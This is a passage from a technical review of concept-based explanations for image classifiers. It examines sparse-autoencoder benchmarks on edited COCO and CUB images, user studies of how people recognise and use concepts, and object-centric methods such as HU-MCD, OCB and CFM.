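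A group also has to be active before the edit to switch off. If the "umbrella" group detects only 40% of the umbrellas in the original scenes, its response can't be stronger than −0.4, even if it switches off correctly every time. A low score on synCOCO can thus mean that the latents responded to the surroundings or that they missed the object in the original scene.

The edited scenes are of good quality but not a random sample. Klotz and colleagues generated 9,000 COCO pairs and filtered them automatically. They then checked the remaining pairs by eye and rejected 36%, mostly because part of the object was still there. The 2,534 pairs they kept cover 79 of the 80 categories. For each scene, they removed the kind of object with the fewest instances, choosing the one that covered the largest area if there was a tie. This favours conspicuous objects over small ones in the background, which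 may make the test easier than one using ordinary street scenes.

synCUB has 2,933 pairs and probably contains more errors. In a blind check of pairs that had passed the automatic filter, reviewers rejected about 11%.

### When a good match stops being informative

On synCUB, the autoencoders that matched the labels better also tended to respond better to the edits. On synCOCO, Klotz and colleagues found that this correlation was close to zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents.

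These correlations compare whole autoencoders, so they don't show whether an individual latent that matches a label well is more likely to respond. They do show that, for everyday scenes, the autoencoder that best matches the labels may not be the one whose latents track the objects. One possible reason is that other parts of the scene keep a latent active, as the court, the racket or the player could for the tennis latent after the ball is removed.

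Dictionary size explains much of the divergence. Klotz and colleagues tested sizes from 128 to 4,096 latents. With CLIP's vectors for COCO scenes, matching improved up to about 512 to 1,024 latents and then levelled off. The perturbation score rose over the same range, then fell for most types of autoencoder. JumpReLU's score fell only at 4,096 latents. Matryoshka's kept improving up to 2,048 but was lower overall than the other types' scores.

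On CUB, BatchTopK matched the labels best with 512 latents and Matryoshka with 256, and their responses to the edits followed a similar pattern. TopK's matches, however, improved up to 2,048 latents, while its perturbation score peaked early and fell sharply. A good match to the labels can therefore be misleading in images of single birds too.

Klotz and colleagues suggest that COCO requires more latents than CUB because its images are more visually complex. The number of training images may also contribute to the difference. CUB has about 11,800 photographs, far fewer than COCO, and two types of autoencoder reconstructed new CUB photographs less accurately as their dictionaries grew, which Klotz and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Training on a COCO sample the same size as CUB would show how much of the difference comes from the scenes.

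The best dictionary size also varies with the encoder and the type of autoencoder. With DINOv2, large dictionaries lost much less of their response to removed objects than with CLIP. On synCUB, Matryoshka autoencoders did best at the largest sizes. Moderate dictionaries are still a reasonable default.

The number of active latents also needs to be chosen carefully. Klotz and colleagues had set it to 32 because of CUB's attributes, but in a test with 1,024 latents, 32 also gave the best response to removed objects on synCOCO. Matching became worse on both datasets with 64 or more active latents.

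### Checks with untrained autoencoders

An autoencoder with random weights has learned nothing, so a useful score should fall sharply when it replaces a trained one. Klotz and colleagues tested this, along with purely random activations, on both collections. The matching score dropped clearly, and the perturbation score fell almost to zero.

Other common scores did worse. The monosemanticity score, averaged over all latents, changed little on either collection. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that it was designed for single latents rather than whole autoencoders, so it may still be useful for comparing two latents. A score based on a predictor trained to link latents to labelled attributes passed the test on COCO but not on CUB. Another, which measures whether neighbouring photographs stay neighbours after encoding, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

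Klotz and colleagues also checked whether an edit changed latents it should not have affected. On average, the groups for 12% of the unchanged labels switched on or off in synCOCO, compared with 21% in synCUB. They consider this low. But if the average covers all 79 other COCO categories, removing one object would change the groups for about nine of them.

### Failures on photographs of single birds

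Concepts can also fail badly in images without clutter. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which add concepts to an already trained classifier. For each concept, they computed a TCAV-style vector from photographs with and without it. They then trained a new final layer to predict the class from the concept scores.

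The test covers 112 concepts and uses only CUB's single-object photographs, so any failure must have a cause other than a crowd of objects.

The concept existence metric measures how many of the most important concepts appear in the photograph's labels. A concept's importance is its score multiplied by its weight for the predicted class. Among correctly classified birds, the most important concept was present 55% of the time. For the top five concepts, the average was 46%. In one correctly classified example, the most important concept was "white throat", but the bird was an American Redstart, which has a black throat.

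The concept scores themselves were much more accurate. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by score, without the class weights, the top concept was present in 84% of all test photographs. Most of the errors therefore appear when the final layer applies the class weights to the concept scores.

Some of these apparent errors may be cases where the model correctly uses a concept's absence. When a concept's score and weight are both negative, their product is positive and counts as evidence for the class. If a low score for "white throat" counts as evidence for American Redstart, the model is sensibly using the absence of a white throat. The metric would still count the concept as a failure because the bird doesn't have one. Listing "white throat" in the explanation would mislead a reader whether or not the model is using absence, but if it is, changing the label to "no white throat" might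 be enough to fix the explanation.

The concept location metric checks whether a concept's most active region contains the right body part. CUB marks only the centre of each part, so the metric can't use IoU. Aysel and colleagues select a fixed share of the photograph's pixels, where the concept is strongest, and check whether the centre of the part falls inside that region. The last column below gives the rate for a randomly placed region of the same size.

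| Share of the photograph | Centre inside the region, most important concept | Random region |
|---|---|---|
| One twelfth | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| One quarter | 33.4% | 25% |
| One half | 59.0% | 50% |

The concepts are only slightly better than chance at locating their parts. This small advantage may come from locating the bird rather than the part, since a region anywhere on the bird is more likely to contain its wing than a region in the sky. In one photograph, the concept "grey leg" covered the bird's whole body, and in another, "blue crown" was strongest near the leg.

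Aysel and colleagues attribute such failures partly to natural correlations. Animals with hooves tend to have four legs and eat grass, so a network can predict "hooves" from other features even when tall grass hides the feet. The same happens with a bird's crown and legs, which usually appear together. This is the same co-occurrence problem as with the person and the surfboard, except that the correlated features belong to a single animal.

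*CFM* ran a related check on multi-object scenes from COCO, with a language model as the judge instead of human labels. For each photograph, the judge decided whether each of the ten strongest concepts was present, based on its name. *CFM*'s names were correct 42.8 percentage points more often than names drawn at random from its own list. The advantage was 26.2 points for MSAE and 20.4 for DN-CBM, both of which encode whole images. This favours patches over whole images in everyday scenes, but the models also name their concepts differently, and a good concept with a bad name would fail the test.

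### Missing and unreliable labels

An incorrect label can cause a correct concept detection to be scored as an error. In CUB, Klotz and colleagues found a photograph of a bird with a visibly striped breast that was not labeled as striped. Their matching score counts detecting the stripes as a false alarm.

Missing labels have a similar effect. Suppose a latent is active in exactly the 20 photographs that show a dog, but the annotators overlooked the small dogs in four of them. The latent's F1 score falls from 1 to 32/36, or 0.89, although its activations are all correct. Those four photographs would also count as zeros in the consistency score. Annotators are more likely to overlook something in a busy street than in a portrait, so missing labels could make concepts in complex scenes look worse than they are.

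Sometimes the necessary labels don't exist. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether concept methods rank concepts by their real influence on a classifier. They hid each concept in photographs that contained it and recorded how much the probability of a class changed. For CelebA, they had outlines of facial features. For COCO-Stuff, they used 103 concepts from Broden, a collection of labelled visual concepts. The COCO photographs had no outlines for these concepts, so they used an image-segmentation model to draw them.

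The table shows how well several methods' rankings agreed with these measured effects, where a rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement. Each range covers three image classifiers. Three rows are post-hoc concept bottlenecks that imitate the classifier, each built on a different network.

| Method | CelebA | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.19–0.32 | 0.03–0.12 |
| Bottleneck on ResNet-18 | 0.16–0.26 | 0.02–0.06 |
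| Bottleneck on SigLIP | 0.20–0.29 | 0.16–0.21 |
| Bottleneck on CLIP | 0.14–0.20 | 0.17–0.21 |
| *Hide and Seek* | 0.42–0.62 | 0.26–0.34 |

TCAV agreed less with the measured effects on the everyday scenes of COCO-Stuff than on faces for all three classifiers. So did the method that Tokas and colleagues propose, which resembles the test because it also hides concepts. The bottleneck built on CLIP, however, did slightly better on COCO-Stuff with every classifier.

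The CelebA results are also less certain because the dataset contributes only 52 pairs of a class and a concept. With so few pairs, unrelated rankings would typically have a correlation between about -0.14 and 0.14, and TCAV's lowest result on faces, 0.19, is not far above that. COCO-Stuff contributes 2,060 pairs, so its low correlations are more certain.

The concepts also differ in how easily they can be located. A face concept such as "eyeglasses" has a clear position, but the Broden concepts include "black" and "blurry", which are hard to outline or hide. Errors in the machine-drawn outlines would add noise to the measured effects and lower the correlation for every method. TCAV learned its face concepts from CelebA's own training photographs but its COCO-Stuff concepts from Broden, so some of its drop in correlation may come from using concept vectors on a different collection from the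 one that produced them. The very different ADE20K and Pascal vectors for the same concepts would suggest this.

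## What people recognise when shown the concepts

Seven user studies from 2019 to 2026 tested whether people can recognise and use concepts. Depending on the study, participants picked out an image that did not belong, named or matched concepts, rated them, or used them to predict a classifier's output. Someone can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another, for example by spotting the odd image out of six without finding a word for what the other five share. The evidence about clutter is indirect, because none of the studies varied the number of objects in the photographs while keeping the concept method fixed. Four used ImageNet, whose photographs researchers treat as single-object, and only two focused on scenes.

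### Spotting the intruder

In an intruder test, a participant sees several images that supposedly share a concept and one that does not, and picks out the odd one. Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 people this task with six images at a time, using segments that ACE had cut from ImageNet photographs. Participants found the intruder 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts, compared with 17% expected from guessing. Both scores were nearly perfect, so the task was too easy to reveal small differences in quality.

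Fel, Picard and colleagues made the intruder test harder by taking the intruder from another concept of the same ImageNet class. Their 36 experts and 37 laypeople saw five crops at a time, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Experts found the intruder 70% of the time for CRAFT's original concepts and 75% for the sub-concepts that CRAFT produces by splitting them. Laypeople found it 61% and 67% of the time, and only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant. These scores are lower than ACE's 99%, probably more because of the similar intruders than because of the concepts.

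Backgrounds could make this test misleading on cluttered images. If five photographs show traffic lights in streets and the sixth shows a kitchen, participants can find the intruder without noticing the traffic lights. The intruder would need to show the same kind of street without traffic lights.

### Naming and matching

Ghorbani and colleagues also asked participants to describe each of ACE's concepts in one word. On average, 56% of participants used the most common word for a concept or a synonym, and 77% of the answers were among the two most common. People therefore agreed less about what a concept was than about which images belonged to it.

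*ConEx* compared three methods on five ImageNet classes with 58 participants. Each participant saw a photograph with one concept highlighted, along with five candidate concepts from the same class, each represented by ten example images. They had to find the candidate that matched the highlighted region, say which candidates they could recognise, and describe those in a word or two. The last two rows of the table use word vectors to compare these descriptions, and a higher number means more similar wording.

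| Measure | ACE | MCD | *ConEx* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 58.5% | 34.3% | 72.1% |
| Concepts that participants found recognisable | 49.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

Participants recognised many of MCD's concepts but often failed to match them, perhaps because concepts from the same class looked too much alike. If two concepts both look like "fur", a viewer can name each one and still not know which one is highlighted in the photograph.

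The matching scores have no clear chance level. Participants could select up to three of the five candidates, and three random selections would include the right one 60% of the time. The benefit of guessing depends on how the researchers scored multiple selections.

*ConEx* also had an advantage that has little to do with the classifier. Before the method computes concept vectors, a language model proposes attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears", and a segmentation model finds them in the photographs. Its concepts so start out with names, which the concepts discovered by ACE and MCD may lack. *ConEx* also checks how well the proposed attributes cover the labelled object, which favours parts of the object over its surroundings. Its lead is therefore weak evidence of how recognisable discovered concepts would be in a crowded scene.

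Two studies tested the names that a method assigns to its latents. In the *CFM* study, crowd workers saw the five images that most strongly activated a latent, with the active regions marked, and described the concept in one or two words. The study used 908 latents and 92 controls made from unrelated images, and kept the answers of 107 participants. Their descriptions were closer in meaning to *CFM*'s names than to names drawn at random from its list. The difference was highly significant, but with this many answers even a modest advantage would be highly significant, so the p-value does not measure how good the names are.

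Benou and Riklin Raviv asked 32 volunteers to choose names for 15 patch-level latents from a model trained on ImageNet. For each latent, the volunteers saw five images with maps of where the latent was active. They could choose the name from the researchers' own method, the name from an older method called CLIP-Dissect, a random name, or "none of the above". They preferred the new method's names to CLIP-Dissect's. The study only used latents that the two methods had named differently, so it does not show how often either method names a typical latent correctly.

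The difference between the two methods matters in cluttered scenes. CLIP-Dissect compares a latent's activity with descriptions of whole images, so it may call a latent for licence plates "car". The new method compares the activity with individual patches. To test naming separately from the quality of the latents, Benou and Riklin Raviv used human-drawn outlines of 40 parts in PartImageNet as if they were perfect latents. The new method named 18 parts correctly and gave eight the name of the whole object. CLIP-Dissect named 15 correctly and gave 11 the name of the whole object. So even in images with only one object, like these, a concept that marks exactly the right region can get the wrong name.

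### Ratings of clarity and consistency

In a separate test of *ConEx*, participants rated its sets of concepts for ten ImageNet classes on a ten-point scale. The average was 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well the concepts fitted the class. These ratings are high, but participants rated no other method's concepts for comparison. The rating for fit is also the least surprising, since the language model had generated the concepts as typical attributes of each class. A list such as "black nose, floppy ears, wavy fur" would fit "golden retriever" well even if the classifier used none of these features.

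The *CFM* study asked crowd workers to rate the consistency of latents from 1 to 5, again showing the five images that activated each latent most strongly, with the active regions marked. After filtering, ratings from 152 participants remained. They considered more than half of the concepts mostly or completely consistent, and more than 80% of the ratings were at least "somewhat consistent".

The researchers mixed in 92 controls whose images came from different latents, and excluded anyone who rated a control above 3. This removes careless participants, but the controls can't serve as an independent baseline because the filter guarantees that their ratings are low.

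Latents that were active less often got slightly better ratings for consistency, and their names matched people's descriptions slightly better. *CFM* attributes this to general concepts being active on more varied photographs, so their examples look less alike. This fits the idea that semantic diversity makes concepts harder to recognise. But the study grouped latents by how often they were active, not by how many objects their images contained, and general concepts may be harder to name even on simple images.

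The study's format also removes much of the difficulty of clutter. Participants saw only the strongest examples, which can hide weaker, unrelated ones, and the marked regions showed them where to look.

People also judged links between concepts. In *CFM*, a latent can be the parent of a narrower one. For example, "motor car" might be the parent of "tyre". Participants rated most of the 990 pairs they saw as mostly or fully related. Benou and Riklin Raviv use one sparse autoencoder for whole images and another for patches, and learn which patch-level latents contribute to each image-level latent. Their 32 volunteers judged ten of these links and ten from a simpler method that counts how often latents are active together. For each link, the volunteers looked at three images with a highlighted region and decided whether the region was a meaningful part of a named object, such as a burrito.

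Participants accepted the learned links more often, and the acceptance rates varied less. However, the instructions allowed them to accept a region that covered the whole object. The task therefore tested whether a latent's region excluded the background and unrelated objects, but not whether it isolated a part. The researchers also drew the image-level latents from the quarter that responded most selectively to a single ImageNet class, which left out latents that respond to general properties of a scene.

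### Concepts that fit the scene imprecisely

A viewer may recognise a concept without noticing that it fits a particular photograph badly. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested this with 33 participants and 60 railway photographs. Müller invented the decisions about whether the people in each photograph were in danger, though participants believed an AI had made them. Müller also put the concepts together by hand, which allowed precise control over what was wrong with them.

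Each concept consisted of five snippets from other railway photographs, most of them showing a person and the tracks. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how well the AI had done its job. The table gives the average ratings, with examples of the snippets for a photograph of someone walking on the tracks.

| Type of concept | What the snippets show | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
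| Generalised | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking, on tracks or elsewhere | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

Participants clearly noticed when a concept lost the connection to the tracks that makes the situation dangerous. But they rated the generalised concepts no higher than those that consistently showed the wrong action. Müller had expected them to value generalisation as a sign that the AI had understood the situation. Instead, when they mentioned variety among the snippets, they mostly complained that there was too much of it. Some said a concept was too imprecise, but nobody said one was too precise.

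Viewers' preference for uniform examples could affect any study of concepts in varied scenes. A concept that correctly picks out people on tracks will have varied examples if the people are doing different things, and viewers may rate it lower for that. Lower ratings on complex images could therefore come partly from this preference.

Participants also left key features out of their descriptions. They mentioned the relation to the tracks for 94% of the precise concepts but the action for only 56%. For the irrelevant concepts, only 42% of the descriptions mentioned a surface feature such as clothing, although that was all the snippets had in common. Some participants just wrote "person". If a real classifier relied on blue jeans, many viewers might not notice this even when looking at the right examples.

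The ratings also depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the decision. When the AI called a situation dangerous, participants rated it 40.7 on average if they disagreed, even with a precise concept, and 44.3 if they agreed, even with an irrelevant one. A general rating of an AI's performance is therefore a poor measure of concept quality.

Müller's participants were not railway experts. Train drivers pay more attention to what people are doing, so they might have judged the wrong actions more harshly. The study also had no concepts that consistently showed the wrong relation to the tracks, so it can't show whether people would distinguish a consistently wrong relation from one that varied.

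### Explaining scenes with labelled concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues studied a scene classifier trained on Places365. They explained each label with a weighted list of concepts that people had specified. In the example they gave participants, the score for "golf course" is

$$2.61\,\text{grass} - 1.94\,\text{building} + 1.85\,\text{sky} - 1.75\,\text{wall} + 1.03\,\text{person} - 0.87\,\text{road} + 3.71$$

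Each concept counts as 1 if it is in the photograph and 0 otherwise. A photograph with grass and sky but none of the other concepts scores 2.61 + 1.85 + 3.71 = 8.17. Ramaswamy and colleagues found the weights by running the classifier on photographs with labelled contents and fitting a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from those labels.

Changing the labelled collection changed the explanation a great deal, even though the classifier stayed the same. With ADE20K, the most important concepts for "corn field" were field, plant, sky and streetlight. With Pascal, they were tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard. The collections also differ in their photographs. Bedroom photographs in ADE20K tend to show the whole room, while those in Pascal tend to show a person or animal on a bed.

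Names for individual channels changed too. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the method of Bau and colleagues to name 123 channels with each collection. They report 60 channels with very different names in the main text, but 69 in the appendix. One channel was named "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. Only seven of the 69 channels responded strongly to both of their concepts, so polysemanticity seems to explain few of these pairs.

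To measure how well each collection represents what the classifier learned, the researchers replaced the classifier's final layer and trained the new one to reproduce the original labels. The new layer succeeded for 75.7% of the photographs in ADE20K and 63.7% in Pascal. The same test on a bird classifier gave 89.3% with CUB photographs, which resemble its training images. An explanation based only on concept labels has less information than the network's own features, so a poorly matched collection limits the explanation too. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled images similar to the classifier's training data.

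### Concepts that are harder to learn than the label

Explaining "bathroom" with "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network detects these objects and infers the room from them. That would be implausible if the network could recognise bathrooms more reliably than toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers to detect each concept from the features of an ImageNet network. They compared the results using normalised average precision, which corrects for differences in how common things are.

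The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the Places365 labels. The label "bathroom" scored 43.3%, compared with 39.9% for toilet, 18.8% for shower, 12.6% for countertop, 11.1% for bathtub and 9.6% for screen door. For all ten scene labels examined, the five most important concepts in the explanation included at least one that was harder than the label.

A small object is hard to find in a scene, whereas the general layout and surfaces of a room may be enough to identify it. But clutter cannot fully explain the gap, which was even larger for CUB's images of single birds, with medians of 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

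Some of the gap may arise because the label scores came from networks trained for those labels, while the concept detectors used features learned for another task. Using features from a Places365 network instead made no significant difference for the scene concepts, but that network had not learned to detect the concepts either. The results are a good reason to doubt that "bathroom" depends on "screen door", though they do not prove that the network ignores it.

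### How many concepts people can use

The most practical test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict a classifier's output. Fel, Picard and colleagues found that CRAFT's concepts did so in two of three test scenarios. Ramaswamy and colleagues studied how the number of concepts affects the result. They showed 125 crowd workers photographs of homes and hotels, or of shops, markets, cities and towns, which usually contain many objects.

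Participants ticked the concepts they could see in the photograph. The interface used these ticks to calculate explanation scores for four possible labels, and participants then guessed which label the classifier had chosen. One group saw no concepts, only ten example photographs for each label. The researchers used only photographs for which a perfect set of ticks would give the classifier's label the highest score.

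| Explanation | Participants | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 25 | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the participants' ticks gave the correct label the highest score. Guessing would give 25%. All four results are close together, and with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, the small advantage over example photographs could easily be chance. Participants also took less time with the photographs.

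The drop in recognition from 71.7% to 56.8% is larger, but the number of concepts may not be the only cause. Participants spent about 2.2 seconds per concept with eight concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32, so they may have rushed. The longer lists also contained different concepts. One list of 32 included "pedestal", "spotlight" and "trade name", as well as pairs that are hard to tell apart, such as "pot" and "flowerpot" or "stairs" and "stairway". Adding such concepts would lower the average even if people recognised the original eight as well as before.

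The recommended maximum of 32 concepts is based mainly on participants' preferences. After seeing that explanations with more concepts account for more of the classifier's predictions, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Participants never had to recognise 64 concepts in a photograph, so the study did not find a point at which performance drops sharply. They also knew little about machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues note that engineers looking for faults might accept longer explanations.

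### Scenes that need more concepts

Thirty-two concepts are enough to name everything in many photographs, since even COCO images average only a few object categories, plus materials such as grass and sky. But an explanation of a scene label also has to rule out other labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues explain the label "bedroom" with 37 concepts, many of which count against it, such as "coffee table", "sofa" and "sink". A viewer has to check the photograph for all of these, even if none is there.

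Sparse autoencoders can easily exceed the limit. An image-level autoencoder with 32 active latents just meets it. *CFM* averages 12 active latents in each of 196 patches, or 2,352 activations per photograph. If each latent covered 80 patches, as might happen with one large object on a plain background, there would be about 29 different latents to look at. If each covered only 20 patches of a varied street, there would be about 118, and the photograph would be much harder to explain even if every latent were clear.

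The usual solution is to show only the most important concepts. Benou and Riklin Raviv, for example, illustrate a prediction with its most important image-level concept and three patch-level concepts linked to it. How much this leaves out depends on how the evidence is distributed. A list of eight concepts would include all the evidence for "taxi" if it came equally from eight concepts, but 7% of the evidence for "street" if it came equally from 118. Real contributions are less even, so the top eight would usually account for more than 7%. But a longer list may not help the viewer, as the participants who worked with 32 concepts found.

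## Methods that separate the objects

Explanations of crowded photographs get long and mixed partly because most concept methods process several objects at once. Researchers have tried cutting the image into segments before looking for concepts, cropping a box around each object, learning concepts from small patches, and explaining one detected object at a time. They have tested these approaches in different ways, so the results can't be used to rank them. Some methods rely on another network to determine what counts as an object, which can make concepts easier to recognise without making them more faithful to the classifier.

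### Segmenting the image first

ACE cut photographs along colour boundaries, which need not follow objects. Grobrügge and colleagues replaced this step with Segment Anything (SAM), a network that outlines objects and their parts in almost any photograph. Their method, Human-Understandable MCD (HU-MCD), otherwise follows MCD closely:

1. Run SAM on 400 training photographs of a class and keep the finest division it offers, ignoring masks that cover less than 1% of the image.
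2. Run each segment through the classifier with the rest of the photograph hidden, and record its activation vector.
3. Group vectors that help to rebuild one another, as MCD does with patches.
4. Use PCA to find the main directions in each group. These directions span the concept.
5. Split the class score between the concepts and a leftover part, using MCD's completeness relation.

The second step is difficult because a convolutional network requires a full rectangle of pixels. ACE fills the hidden area with grey, but the network responds to the grey too. HU-MCD passes the mask through the network alongside the image and, at each layer, discards any values that depend only on hidden pixels.

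The original version of this masking scheme pads the edge of each segment with the average of neighbouring pixels. SAM's outlines fit so closely that this padding could turn a car tyre into a uniform blob. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore leave the first layer unmasked, so the network also receives a few pixels around each segment. For a background segment, those pixels could reveal the outline of the missing object, so they shrink any mask that covers more than a quarter of the image.

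In a test of HU-MCD, ACE and MCD, 41 people matched each highlighted region to one of five candidate concepts, the same kind of task that the later *ConEx* study used. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD. They also called 67% of HU-MCD's concepts recognisable, compared with 46% for ACE and 50% for MCD.

MCD's concepts were easier to recognise than to match because many looked alike. When Grobrügge and colleagues counted only concepts that a participant had described differently from the other candidates, MCD's share fell from 50% to 38%, while HU-MCD's fell from 67% to 61%. The percentages depend on the set-up, since ACE scored 58.5% in the *ConEx* study, but HU-MCD's 27-point lead is large enough to suggest that better segments produce more distinct concepts.

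The researchers also removed concepts from 500 test photographs in order of importance and recorded how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. In a second test, they hid everything, then revealed the most important concepts first. HU-MCD did better than ACE in both tests and as well as or better than MCD. In the second test, ACE did little better than revealing concepts at random.

HU-MCD's results come from photographs in ten ImageNet classes, so they do not show how it handles crowded scenes. It can, however, find concepts outside the labelled object. One of its concepts for "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because people hold the frogs for the camera.

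Two of its settings could cause problems in street scenes. A 224 × 224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels, so the 1% limit removes anything smaller than about 500 pixels. A traffic light that fills two patches of 14 × 14 pixels covers only 392, so it would be removed before the search for concepts began.

HU-MCD also sets the number of groups to the average number of segments per photograph, which ranged from 11 for airliners to 20 for police vans. This is more sensible than always using 25 groups, but the average reflects how crowded each photograph is, not how much the photographs differ. If every street scene had 15 segments but the collection contained 60 kinds of thing, the method would still form only 15 groups. A semantically diverse collection could therefore yield too few concepts, as in NMF.

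### Cropping each object

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* introduces a method, OCB, that gives each object its own vector. Unlike HU-MCD, it builds a new classifier instead of explaining an existing one:

1. Run a network that proposes boxes around objects. The experiments used either SAM or Mask R-CNN, a detector trained on COCO's object categories.
2. Remove boxes that are too small, too large or too uncertain. If two boxes have an IoU above 0.5, keep the more certain one. Then keep at most *k* boxes.
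3. Crop each box and enlarge it to the input size. Use SpLiCE to rewrite the crop's CLIP vector as a short list of weighted words, and do the same for the whole photograph.
4. Combine these lists into one.
5. Predict the label from the combined list with a linear layer.

Suppose the weight of "dog" is 0 for a whole street photograph, 0.3 for one crop and 0.2 for another. Taking the maximum gives 0.3, which ignores the number of dogs. The sum is 0.5. Counting the non-zero weights gives 2, which ignores the strength of the evidence. The count can also be wrong, because the whole photograph is one of the inputs and a single dog with a non-zero weight in both the photograph and its own crop is counted twice.

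The experiments covered three tasks. For PASCAL VOC and COCO, the model had to identify all the kinds of object in a photograph, using either COCO's 80 categories or broader groups. For SUN397, it had to identify the kind of scene. The third task used COCOLogic, a new benchmark made from COCO images, with ten labels defined by logical rules. "Empty Seat", for instance, requires a couch or chair and no person, and "Pair of Pets" requires exactly two of cat, dog and bird. Each image satisfies exactly one rule.

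The table gives mean average precision for the first three columns and accuracy for the last two, all in per cent. The second row is a whole-image model with a weaker sparsity penalty, so that it has about as many active concepts as OCB.

| Model | PASCAL VOC | COCO, broad groups | COCO, 80 categories | SUN397 | COCOLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 82.4 | 84.7 | 59.2 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
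| Whole image, more active concepts | 82.9 | 86.3 | 61.7 | 74.9 | 60.0 |
| OCB with SAM | 84.4 | 86.9 | 63.3 | 75.1 | 62.4 |
| OCB with Mask R-CNN | 85.8 | 87.3 | 64.1 | 75.3 | 68.8 |

Crops helped on every dataset, though barely on SUN397, where labels such as "sky" and "mountain" don't depend on separate objects. About half of the gain on COCO's 80 categories came from having more active concepts.

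The gain on COCOLogic depended heavily on the detector. Mask R-CNN raised accuracy by 8.8 points over the whole-image model with more concepts, while SAM raised it by 2.4. Mask R-CNN had already learned the COCO categories from which the rules are built, so its result is a poor guide to the gain on new kinds of object. The labels are also very uneven, ranging from 8,252 images for "Occupied Interior" to 24 for "Animal Meets Traffic". The five rarest labels, including "Pair of Pets", make up about 2% of the total, so a model could fail on all of them with little effect on its accuracy.

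Allowing more boxes did not always help. The next table shows results with Mask R-CNN for different limits on the number of boxes.

| Dataset and way of combining | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 80 categories, maximum | 60.9 | 62.2 | 62.9 | 63.5 | 63.9 | 64.1 |
| PASCAL VOC, maximum | 84.3 | 84.2 | 83.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| COCOLogic, sum | 67.8 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 66.9 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
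| COCOLogic, sum and count | 67.4 | 63.8 | 61.8 | 61.6 | 60.2 | 61.4 |

On COCO, each extra box improved performance because the task is to list everything in the scene. On COCOLogic, the first box gave most of the benefit, and accuracy fell with more than three. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* attributes the drop to faulty or duplicate boxes, which are most harmful when a rule depends on an object's absence or on the number of objects. Accuracy fell more with counts than with sums, probably because a weak false detection adds only a little to a sum but a full 1 to a count.

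A missed box can do as much harm as a false one. If the detector misses a person half hidden behind a couch, the only remaining evidence is the vector for the whole photograph, and SpLiCE often gives small or off-centre objects in that vector a weight of zero. The model may then predict "Empty Seat". Its explanation would accurately show that "person" had no weight, but a reader couldn't tell whether the room was empty or the detector had failed.

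Cropping also removes context. A blurred white disc may be recognisable as a frisbee only because a dog is jumping for it, and a crop of the disc alone could yield "plate". Small crops sometimes produced noisy concepts in the experiments. The whole-photograph list restores some context but doesn't record how the objects relate to one another, such as who is sitting on which chair.

Combining the lists by maximum or sum also loses track of which object each concept came from, so "red" in an explanation might describe the bus or the umbrella. Keeping a separate list for each box preserves this link, but with seven boxes the linear layer has eight times as many inputs. On COCOLogic, using separate lists lowered accuracy from 65.4% to 62.2%.

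The experiments measured accuracy. They did not test whether people recognised the concepts or whether the concepts marked the right objects, and accuracy is weak evidence for either. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* cites earlier work in which similar models classified well even though their concepts matched expert labels poorly.

### Learning concepts from patches

Methods that use patches don't need a segmenter or detector to explain a photograph. But CLIP's patch vectors are noisy, because its training compares only whole images with captions. *CFM* smooths them before looking for concepts, replacing each patch's vector with a weighted average of vectors from patches with similar content. It takes the similarities from DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2. A small added layer learns to predict these similarities, so DINO doesn't have to run on each new photograph.

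A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder then learns 8,192 latents from the smoothed vectors. Smoothing makes a concept's mask more even, but it could also hide small objects. If the similarities grouped a dog's four patches with the pavement around them, averaging would dilute the dog's features before they reached the autoencoder.

The same patches can show how concepts are related. If "tyre" is active almost only where "motor car" is active too, then "motor car" is probably the more general concept. *CFM* measures this with

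$$\mathrm{overlap}(i, j) = \frac{S_{ij}}{S_j}$$

where *S<sub>j</sub>* is the strength of concept *j* added up over all patches, and *S<sub>ij</sub>* is the part of that total on patches where concept *i* is active too. Suppose the strengths of "tyre" add up to 100 over all patches, and 90 of that falls on patches where "motor car" is active. The value is then 0.9, and if this exceeds a threshold, "motor car" becomes a parent of "tyre".

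Links computed from whole images would be misleading. If 90% of cow photographs also show a field, "field" would look like a parent of "cow" with a value of 0.9. Most of a cow's patches show no grass, so the value computed from patches should be much lower. The probes on COCO objects showed that patch vectors contain traces of their surroundings, so some false links may remain. When a language model judged which concept in each pair was the parent, it agreed with *CFM* about 80% of the time, but this figure covers only pairs already considered consistent and related.

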